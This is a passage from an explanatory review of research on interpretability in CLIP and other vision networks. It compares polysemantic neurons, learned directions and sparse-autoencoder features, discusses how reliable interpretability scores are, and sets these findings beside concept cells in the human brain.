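If a neuron mixes two concepts, a picture of one should make CLIP slightly more likely to report the other. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with pairs of categories, such as dogs and deer. For each pair, they found the neurons that most affect CLIP's choice between the two and searched those neurons' descriptions for unrelated words that would favour the wrong answer. Then they used a language model and an image generator to produce pictures that combined the correct object with the things those words describe. They removed pictures that showed the wrong object or lacked the correct one.

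The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the researchers also chose words using the neurons' indirect effects, or took the words whose embeddings best fitted the difference between the two categories.

| Object in the picture → wrong answer | Second-order effects | Indirect effects | Best-fitting words |
|---|---|---|---|
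| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Knowing which concepts share neurons helped for every pair, although for birds and frogs the difference from the best-fitting words is small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the pictures still failed to mislead CLIP. This makes sense if many neurons contribute to each classification, because the rest will usually outweigh a misleading signal from a few.

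In a more useful application, Gandelsman and colleagues also used groups of neurons to find which part of an image shows an object. They averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions were most strongly related to the name of the object's category. This method correctly labelled 78.1% of pixels as object or background, slightly more than the 76.5% for an earlier method based on direct effects.

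These neurons don't fit the idea of one unit per concept well. They are selective, since each matters for few images, but a neuron can cover several concepts, and many neurons can be involved in the same concept. There is still some specialisation. When Gandelsman and colleagues combined the descriptions of all the neurons that were strongly active for an image, the top word came from only one or two of them.

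### Neurons for death and music

The best-known evidence for abstract concepts in CLIP's transformers comes from *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022). The paper used feature visualization to create images that maximise a neuron's total activation over all patches, and compared them with the ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most.

The synthetic image for one neuron in layer 10 resembled skulls and tombstones. The photographs showed bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, and the researchers concluded that the neuron responds to morbidity. For another neuron, the synthetic image showed a disco ball and the photographs showed boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer, so the common theme seemed to be music. In an earlier layer, they found a neuron that seemed to respond to views from above and another that responded to many copies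 of the same object. They did not see such features in vision transformers trained only to classify images.

These neurons respond to more than one kind of object, but the evidence does not establish what they represent. For each of the death and music neurons, Ghiasi and colleagues show one synthetic image and seven of the top ten photographs. "Horror films" or "Halloween" might fit the death neuron's images as well as "death". The researchers also did not test the neurons with printed words, so it is unknown whether the death neuron would respond to the word "death", as a multimodal neuron should.

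The method worked only for neurons in the MLP layers. It produced mostly noise-like patterns for the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that these pack too many features into 768 numbers, while the MLP layers have 3,072. Another possible reason is that the space inside an attention head has no privileged basis.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) suggests how transformers might arrive at abstract concepts. The researchers studied icons for abstract words, such as a face with flames for "angry". They trained transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using a much larger set of features, and traced which features led to the abstract word. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, followed by features for concrete things such as fire, and then the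 abstract concept. Changing the intermediate features confirmed that they contribute to recognising the abstract concept.

If the same is true of Ghiasi's death neuron, it may get much of its input from features for skulls and weapons. Ding and colleagues also found that icons containing written words used a different route, from visual features to textual ones. A picture of fire and the printed word "angry" can therefore lead to the same answer through different features. But these features are learned, up to 1,024 of them can be active at once, and they may not correspond to single neurons.

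Sparse autoencoders provide similar evidence. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in CLIP that responds to car accidents in both news photographs and stylised illustrations. The researchers found no single equivalent in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text, and suggest that language supervision unites such different images. This supports the idea that CLIP's transformers learn concepts independent of visual style, though again as directions and not necessarily as neurons.

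In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and changed it until its embedding matched that of a celebrity's name. With a ViT-B/16, the name "Hugh Jackman" produced a recognisable picture of the actor. The transformer therefore connects his name with his appearance, but the method uses the whole embedding, so it cannot show whether the model has a neuron specific to him.

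### Are transformers more polysemantic than convolutional networks?

Some researchers think that neurons in vision transformers are generally more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks such as ResNets. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) state this as background in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* and cite three papers. Two of them, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, do not compare vision transformers with convolutional networks. The claim therefore depends on the third, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*.

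Dreyer and colleagues collected the images that activate each neuron most and used DINOv2 to measure how similar they are. They call a neuron clear if its images are similar to each other, and polysemantic if the images fall into clusters that differ from each other. ResNets scored higher than vision transformers for clarity, and the researchers also describe the transformers as highly polysemantic. However, there are several reasons why this may not apply to the MLP neurons in CLIP:

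- The three transformers were ImageNet classifiers, not CLIP models.
- The "neurons" were the features just before the final classification layer. In a transformer, these come from the residual stream, which hardly has a privileged basis.
- The method for cropping the top images to their relevant parts didn't work for transformers, so the researchers used a different one for them.
- They checked their scores against human judgements only for neurons in ResNets.

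Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from ReLU. A ResNet applies ReLU to its final features, so they cannot be negative, but the transformers' features can. The researchers therefore counted each transformer feature twice, once for its highest values and once for its lowest.

Their other experiments show that training also affects polysemanticity. When they trained a ResNet-34 with a penalty on its activations, its polysemanticity score fell from 91.5% to 67.0%. The same penalty lowered a ResNet-50's score only from 89.3% to 87.7%. *PURE* (2024) also found polysemantic neurons in a ResNet. Of the 2,048 neurons it examined near the end of the network, a few hundred had top images that split into noticeably distinct groups.

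A study of four ImageNet classifiers also suggests that the distinction between transformers and convolutional networks is too simple. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ranked each network's final features by how much they contributed to its answer for an image, then counted how many of the top features were enough to produce the same answer.

| Network | Type | Median number of features needed |
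|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | 4 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 7 |

ConvNeXt is convolutional but needed more features than ViT-B/16. One of its features was among those needed for at least 1% of the images in each of 534 of the 1,000 categories, compared with 327 categories for a widely shared feature in Swin. A feature that contributes to so many categories is unlikely to represent a single object, but it need not be polysemantic, since it could represent something general such as fur. ResNet-50 is the only one of the four models whose final features come from a ReLU without further normalisation, which fits Dreyer and colleagues' suggested explanation.

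Tests with people give less support for a difference between architectures. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded from their prediction task that neither the architecture nor the training method had improved interpretability.

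## Are single units more meaningful than other directions?

A unit that responds mostly to one subject is not special if a random mixture of the units in its layer would respond just as selectively. Researchers had disagreed for years about whether single units are more meaningful than such mixtures when OpenAI began to examine CLIP's units.

### Units and random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single units of image classifiers, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that individual units have no special role.

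The top images for a direction can look alike, whatever the direction represents, because the images in the collection form clusters in activation space. Suppose dogs are in one place, cars in another and trees in a third. Whichever direction a researcher picks, one of these clusters lies farthest along it, so the top images may well all show the same kind of thing, and almost any direction would seem meaningful.

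*Network Dissection* (2017) applied a stricter test to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, which the researchers had trained to recognise types of places. They counted a unit as interpretable if the parts of an image where it was strongly active overlapped well with the parts people had labelled with a concept. They reasoned that if meaningful directions are everywhere, rotating the axes should change which concepts the axes represent but not how many axes are interpretable. If training lines concepts up with units, a rotation should make the axes less interpretable.

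To draw a random rotation, they filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers and adjusted its columns one by one until all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. They also applied partial rotations. For example, if the full rotation turned a pair of axes by 80 degrees, half of it would turn them by 40. The further they rotated the layer, the fewer interpretable axes they found. A rotation loses no information, so this decline is good evidence that the original axes were special.

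A rough calculation shows why random directions should do badly if features line up with units. A random direction in a layer of n units gives each unit a weight of about 1/√n, which is 1/16 for this layer and about 1/51 for the 2,560 units in the last block of RN50x4. If the units vary independently and by the same amount, an image that activates the Trump unit at 30 standard deviations shifts the activation along a random direction by only about 0.6 standard deviations through that unit, far too little to stand out.

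This fits Goh and colleagues' impression that CLIP's units are easier to interpret than random directions, although they report no measurement. But random directions are a weak comparison, because units could be easier to interpret without matching the features exactly. If every feature in a layer lay 30 degrees away from the nearest unit, that unit would still pick up 87% of the feature's strength, while a typical random direction would pick up about 2%. Units would be much easier to interpret, but a researcher who studied only units would describe every feature slightly wrongly. Comparing units with directions that an algorithm has learned from the activations is a harder test.

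### Tests with people

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units in each network by asking participants to predict which of two images would activate a unit more. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so early layers had as much weight as late ones. In convolutional networks, the units were channels of convolution and normalisation layers and the outputs of blocks. In transformers, they came from the MLP layers.

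The two CLIP models in the study, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, scored about as well as the other networks. In both, later layers outscored early ones by much more than in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. This is mildly encouraging for OpenAI's examples, most of which came from the last block of CLIP's ResNets.

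The study did not compare units with any other directions. Zimmermann and colleagues state that their approach assumes features line up with units. They note that scores above chance make this assumption reasonable but don't rule out other codes. People would also score above chance if a unit's direction were 30 degrees away from a feature's.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using a program instead of people. For each direction, the program takes the five images that activate it most and calculates their average similarity using another network's features. They checked this kind of similarity measure against human answers collected by Zimmermann and colleagues. It matched people's choices fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but less well in later ones, so they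 concentrated on an early layer.

Their "neurons" were the 256 channels at the end of the first group of blocks in a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs. Each channel has its own ReLU, so if units are special anywhere, they should be special here. The competing directions were cluster centres found by running K-means, a clustering algorithm, on the activation patterns. With 256 clusters, as many as there were units, the top images for the clusters were more alike than those for the units. The clusters also did better in an automated version of the prediction task, whether the program compared images by colour, visual structure or category, with the largest gain for colour.

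Klindt and colleagues also added up the activations of every pair of units. Most sums were less coherent than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction were more coherent than either. Adding a second unit helped least when the first was already easy to interpret. This suggests that some units in the layer are close to a feature and others carry part of one.

The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. K-means groups images that activate the layer in similar ways, so a test of whether top images are similar favors its clusters. Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters outperform units in untrained networks, which have not learned any concepts. At least part of the advantage must therefore come from the images and the architecture.

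### Learned directions and human judgement

The best direct comparison with human participants comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people and studied two convolutional ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For neurons, they used 80 channels from each network, measured after the ReLU.

They found the competing directions with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method starts from a table A with one row per image and one column per unit, and approximates it as

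A ≈ ZDᵀ

where neither Z nor D may contain negative numbers. Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the amount of each direction in one image. Nothing can cancel out, so the method has to build each image's activations by adding parts together. For each of the 80 units, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

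Each participant worked with either units or learned directions, not both. In each of 40 trials, nine images on the right strongly activated the unit or direction and nine on the left did not. The participant chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right.

Some trials in the first experiment were too easy. If the right side shows fish and the left side shows dogs, people can pick the new fish without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose left-side images from the same categories as the right-side images or from related ones. They think this only partly solved the problem.

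| Experiment | Correct with units | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the second experiment, the learned directions reduced the error rate from 23.8% to 14.9%. They were also at least as important as the units for the classifiers' decisions, by a gradient-based measure. In both networks, people did better with learned directions from deeper layers, while units showed no significant trend. This matters for CLIP because most of the known multimodal units are in deep layers.

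To find out how far the learned directions were from single units, Colin and colleagues calculated

H(d) = (√p − |d|₁ / |d|₂) / (√p − 1)

where p is the number of units in the layer, |d|₁ is the sum of the direction's weights and |d|₂ is its length. H is 1 if the direction is a single unit and 0 if it gives all units the same weight. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 of them and none on the rest would score (16 − 10) / 15 = 0.40. Real weights are uneven, so a few units may still stand out, but a typical learned direction was clearly not just a unit with some noise.

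The method favours the learned directions in one respect. It starts from the images that activate a unit most and keeps the most common pattern among them, so if a unit responds to both cars and cats, the learned direction will tend to respond to only one. The results therefore show that a clearer direction exists near many units, but not that a set of such directions could describe everything in the layer. Colin and colleagues recommend learning directions from a whole layer as a next step.

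Even so, at least in these classifiers, learned directions were clearer than single units in layers with a privileged basis, where each unit has its own ReLU. Nobody has published the same test for CLIP's ResNets, where training on captions may make features more or less likely to align with single units.

The comparison between networks also depended on which directions people saw. ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equally easy to interpret through their units, but ResNet-50 was easier to interpret through learned directions. Colin and colleagues think that ResNet-50 stores more features in superposition, so its units understate how interpretable its representation is. If so, the similar scores that Zimmermann and colleagues found for nine networks may be a poor measure of how interpretable those networks are overall.

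### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most researchers who look for learned directions in CLIP use sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is trained on the activations of one layer for a large number of images, while the original network stays fixed. If v is the list of activations for one image, the SAE computes

f = σ(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Df + b

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than v. E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the simplest version, training minimises

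|v − v̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is small when v̂ is close to v. The second is small when few features are active, and λ sets the balance between them. Other versions drop the second term, keep only the K largest features for each image, or K on average, and set the rest to zero.

An SAE can find the right features and still lose part of the signal. In the earlier example, two units store "dog", "trumpet" and "snow" at angles of 120 degrees. Suppose an SAE has found these three directions and uses them in both E and D, with no offset. For an image of a dog, v is (1, 0), only the dog feature is active, and the copy is perfect. For a dog with a trumpet, v is (0.5, 0.87). The SAE correctly activates the dog and trumpet features, both at 0.5, and leaves snow at 0, but the copy is (0.25, 0.43), only half as strong as the original.

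### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on a CLIP ViT-L/14. The neurons in their comparison were the coordinates of the class token in the residual stream after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and the coordinates of the final embedding. They measured how far each neuron or SAE feature responds to a single thing with a monosemanticity score:

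MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums cover all pairs of different images n and m. The activation aₙ is rescaled so that the image with the lowest activation gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the two images according to DINOv2. The score is high if images that activate the neuron together also look alike. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by the sum of the weights. That would make the reported scores of 1.00 practically impossible, and the paper itself describes the score as a weighted average.)

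The best raw coordinate scored 0.01 in every layer. In a Matryoshka SAE with as many features as the layer has coordinates, the best feature scored between 0.82 and 0.86. This type of SAE must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of its feature list. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00. These are only the best scores, but in the final embedding about 90% of the features in the equal-width SAE scored higher than the original coordinates. Extra features alone therefore cannot explain the gain.

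The gap is so large partly because images with mid-range activations also count toward the score. Suppose a coordinate reaches its maximum for 10 koalas among 1,000 images, while the other 990 images lie halfway between the lowest and highest values. Each koala pair has a weight of 1 and every other pair has at least 0.25, but the other pairs are so numerous that the koala pairs make up less than 0.04% of the total weight. If koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and all other pairs have 0.01, the coordinate scores 0.01. If the other 990 images were at the lowest value, it would score 0.9, even though the top images would be the same.

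Most SAE features are zero for most images, while residual stream coordinates take positive and negative values all the time. A score of 0.01 for the best of about a thousand coordinates is therefore close to what one would expect, whatever their top images show. A perfect score isn't clear evidence of a concept either. It requires all the images that activate the feature to be almost identical, so a feature could get one by responding to only a few near-duplicates.

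Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the top 16 images for pairs of neurons and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score in 79% of cases, and in 93.5% when the two neurons' scores were far apart. This supports the score as a summary of top images. It is weaker support for the scores of raw coordinates, which depend mostly on images in the middle of the range.

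The clearer features also don't fully describe the activations. An SAE with about 20 active features per image accounted for 66.8% of the variance in the activations. With only one active feature per image, the features were clearer still, but the SAE accounted for 31.3%.

Pach and colleagues found causal evidence that single SAE features can carry a concept. They inserted an SAE after the CLIP encoder of LLaVA and raised one feature at every image position. Raising a pencil feature turned LLaVA's love poem into a poem about pencils, although the input image was blank. In a larger test, they raised one feature at a time and asked LLaVA to describe an image in one word. The answers moved towards the feature's top images by about half the difference between a random category name and the correct one.

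### How many directions can steer CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with neurons by their effect on CLIP's output. The neurons were also coordinates of the residual stream, which has 768 in the ViT-B/32 they used. The SAE had 49,152 features, 64 for each coordinate.

Joseph and colleagues set one feature or coordinate to a very high value at all image positions and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. A feature's steerability is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over many images. If the intervention moves all the probability evenly onto n words, each rises by about 1/n, and the sum is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. They called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words in this simple case.

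In the deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of features met this standard, as did a similar share of raw coordinates. A sample of 12,000 features from layer 11 contained 1,322 steerable ones, including about 100 that could move all the probability to one concept. At that rate, the whole SAE would have about 5,400 steerable features, compared with roughly 80 to 115 among the 768 coordinates.

Joseph and colleagues also counted how many words they could reach in this way. A quarter of the coordinates reached about 50 of the 5,000 words, and a quarter of the SAE features reached about 550. That is 11 times as many words from a sample 64 times as large, so each word took about 22 features, compared with about 4 coordinates. This comparison is a little unfair to the features, because a larger set is more likely to contain several that lead to the same word. Still, the result shows that the SAE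 offers many more useful directions, not that a typical feature is more useful than a typical coordinate. Steering the same number of random directions would show how much of the gain comes simply from having more directions.

A feature can also have a high steerability score without having a single meaning. Joseph and colleagues note that a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two related words.

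The SAE did better in their tests on practical tasks. In one, CLIP had to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour can mislead it. Setting the SAE's features for blond hair to zero raised accuracy on CLIP's worst group from 77.8% to 81.1%. The same procedure with raw coordinates never raised it above 78.9%. For photographs with misleading handwritten labels, removing features that respond to printed words raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. This required removing 495 features, so the SAE had spread the response to writing across hundreds of them.

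### Doubts about the scores

People can check only a small number of features, so researchers increasingly rely on automated scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. A language model explains in writing what activates a feature, and a model then uses that explanation to make predictions about new examples. The feature's score depends on how good those predictions are.

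Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted this procedure to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into 16 squares and had one model describe every square in words. A language model read the descriptions for a feature's top images, guessed what the squares with high activations had in common, and used its guess to predict the activations in other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In a survey, people's scores on the same task correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the survey covered only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

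They then trained three types of SAE on three image encoders and three datasets, and compared the automated score with several standard measures, including monosemanticity. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of those went in the expected direction. The automated score and monosemanticity did not agree. The SAE with the highest average monosemanticity, 0.106, had an automated score of 0.16, while the one with the highest automated score, 0.43, had an average monosemanticity of 0.001.

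Some of this disagreement may come from how monosemanticity was calculated. If Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as printed, they divided by the number of all pairs, which lowers the scores of features that are active in few images. This could explain why, for every combination of encoder and dataset, the SAEs with the most active features had the highest monosemanticity and those with the fewest had the lowest. The descriptions in words also lose visual detail, and one of the three types of SAE kept about half of its features active, which is hardly sparse. The encoders were DINOv2, a vision transformer and SigLIP, so the scores for OpenAI's CLIP could differ. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on any one measure when comparing units with features.

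A more basic problem is that features can get good scores even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. To score a feature, they gave a language model the feature's explanation and passages with some words marked, and asked whether the marked words fit the explanation.

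In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each input word with new random numbers every time it occurred. Their results suggest that a random network preserves enough of its input's structure for an SAE to find. A feature that responds to one word is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything about that word.

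Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to one or a few. A similar test for CLIP would check whether a feature responds to a photograph, a drawing and the printed name of the same thing, which look very different. A random network would probably fail this test, but a score based only on how alike a feature's top images look would be lower for features that respond to such varied images. Unit 244, which responds to Spider-Man, real spiders and the word "spider", might well get a low monosemanticity score.

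*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public evaluation data that can also inflate automated scores, along with checks that remove or separate these shortcuts. Korznikov and colleagues had already found that SAEs with largely random parts score almost as well as fully trained ones. The tests with human participants avoid some of these problems but not all, since Klindt and colleagues found an advantage for clusters even in untrained networks.

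### What counts as a neuron

The studies also use the word "neuron" for different things. A layer gets a privileged basis when the network applies a nonlinear function to each of its units separately. The last column of this table shows whether the network does this for each kind of "neuron".

| Study | Network | What it calls neurons or units | Separate nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | AlexNet | Channels of the fifth convolutional layer | Yes |
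| Zimmermann and colleagues | Nine networks, two of them CLIP | Channels in convolutional networks, MLP layers in transformers | Mostly |
| Klindt and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Channels at the end of an early group of blocks | Yes |
| Colin and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG16 | Channels after the ReLU | Yes |
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Coordinates of the residual stream and the final embedding | No |
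| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Coordinates of the residual stream | No |

In both comparisons between SAE features and neurons in CLIP, there was therefore little reason to expect the coordinates used as neurons to be meaningful. SAE features beat those coordinates, but this is not evidence against the hidden units of CLIP's MLP layers or the channels of its ResNets. Testing those would require training an SAE on their activations and comparing its features with the units themselves.

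A study of language models suggests that this choice can matter a great deal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units or features that explains how Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They call such a set a circuit. To test one, they replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

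faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 when everything is replaced and 3.8 when only the circuit works normally, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced the circuit and left the rest alone.

Earlier studies had used the outputs of the MLP layers as neurons. These are coordinates of what the layer adds to the residual stream, so they have no separate nonlinearity. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units inside the MLP layers instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each unit's importance, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results in both tests, making the circuits as small as those built from SAE features. Units also describe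 the model exactly, while an SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained.

Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the privileged basis of the hidden units. If the same holds for CLIP, its MLP neurons could compare much better with SAE features than its residual stream coordinates did. But verb forms are a narrow task, and CLIP's neurons may represent images differently from how Llama's represent grammar. The units in a small circuit also need not have clear meanings, since a few hundred units that each respond to several unrelated things can still perform a task together.

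## Similar cells in the human brain and in language models

Single units that respond to one person also occur in the human brain and in language models trained only on text. These systems learn from very different material, so CLIP's person units are less likely to be an accident of its training on captioned images. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about what it means when a cell responds to one person, and much of that argument applies to CLIP.

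### The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry cells

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and chose their positions only for clinical reasons. Fine wires at the electrode tips detected electrical pulses, or spikes, from nearby neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for forming memories.

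In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each, for one second each time. The researchers worked out which pictures had activated a neuron and, later the same day, showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each celebrity, landmark, animal or object in them.

Of the 993 recorded units, only 343 were single neurons. The other 650 were multi-units, which are signals from several neurons that the analysis could not separate, so "unit" has a looser meaning here than in CLIP. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it typically fired at least two spikes and its response exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations. 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average.

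Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether each unit responded to a particular person or object, and not just to one photograph, by calculating the area under its ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of that person or object activates the unit more than a randomly chosen picture of something else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A unit passed if its area was larger than the areas for 99 random sets of pictures. Of the 132 units, 51 passed, of which 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

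One neuron, in a patient's left hippocampus, fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, which included photographs of her with Brad Pitt. The area under its ROC curve for this distinction was 1.00. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of someone else as Catwoman.

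A multi-unit in the same study responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The buildings' similar shapes could explain the response to both of them, but not the response to the words.

Such responses to names were uncommon. The researchers tested written names in 18 of their 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units (6%) responded to a subject and its name but to no other name. Most of the 51 invariant units therefore did not meet the standard for a multimodal neuron in CLIP, which has to respond to writing as well as to pictures. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later report of a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

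### The grandmother-cell debate

In the most extreme version of the grandmother-cell hypothesis, only one neuron represents a given person. In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) accept that grandmother cells could in principle produce the sparse and abstract responses found in this brain region, but consider this unlikely.

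Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* explains that the patient must have many Jennifer Aniston neurons, because the researchers would have had a minuscule chance of finding the only one among billions. If there were only one, losing it would also erase everything the patient knew about her.

Some cells also respond to more than one subject. In the 2005 study, eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of these were multi-units, so some may have combined the activity of neurons that each responded to only one subject. But the Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*.

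The patients also saw too few pictures to rule out other responses. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things that a person can recognise, and the patient sees pictures of 94 different things. The neuron has a 38% chance of responding to at least one of them. If it does, it has a 78% chance of responding to exactly one, so most such neurons that respond would appear to be specific to one thing.

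Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many subjects a typical neuron has. They used a number a, the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that activate a given neuron, and started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a neuron responds to s out of S pictures, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each value proportional to

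aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

The average of this distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2). For 88 pictures, it is 1.1% if the neuron responds to none and 2.2% if it responds to one. A single neuron is therefore weak evidence, and Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to all the neurons recorded in a session. Using 1,425 units from 11 patients, they estimated that a is about 0.54%.

For someone who recognises 20,000 things, a grandmother cell would respond to only one of them, or 0.005%. In a fully distributed code, each neuron would respond to half of them. The estimate is therefore too high for grandmother cells and too low for a fully distributed code, by a factor of about a hundred in each case.

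If 0.54% of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to a typical subject, that is about five million neurons. Each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things an adult can recognise. Waydo and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits because most neurons near an electrode stay silent and so are missing from the data, and because the patients saw mainly familiar subjects, which may activate more neurons.

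Their calculation assumes that all the neurons have the same value of a. Collins and Jin (2007), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, analysed the 2005 results without this assumption and found two populations. In their account, less than about 5% of the cells use a distributed code, and a much more selective population may consist of grandmother cells. They also argue that grandmother cells could store information efficiently but would need cells with a distributed code alongside them.

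Part of the debate is about terminology. Many neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing, because a cell whose activity has a meaning cannot, by definition, belong to a population code. But that definition excludes what Olah calls composition, where meaningful units combine to represent something else. If a meaningful cell can also be part of a larger code, finding one does not show which code the brain or CLIP uses.

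### Recent recordings

Newer studies confirm that some neurons respond to both pictures and names, but suggest that many selective neurons are less abstract than the famous examples.

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. For each patient, they chose up to 12 pictures that had activated the patient's neurons and made them into a short story for the patient to learn. They found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these (27%) also responded to the written name of what it showed. The 2005 study selected units differently, so its 6% is not directly comparable, but the 27% suggests that responses to names are not rare.

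The patients then recalled the story. In the five seconds before the next picture appeared as feedback, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when the patient had to recall the person or thing those cells respond to. Concept cells can therefore be active without a picture, whereas CLIP's image encoder computes activations only when it receives an image.

In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) propose that many of these neurons respond to what objects look like. They showed 15 patients 500 photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. They used an image classifier to arrange the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking objects close together. Of the 874 neurons they analysed, 89 responded mainly to pictures in a particular region of the map.

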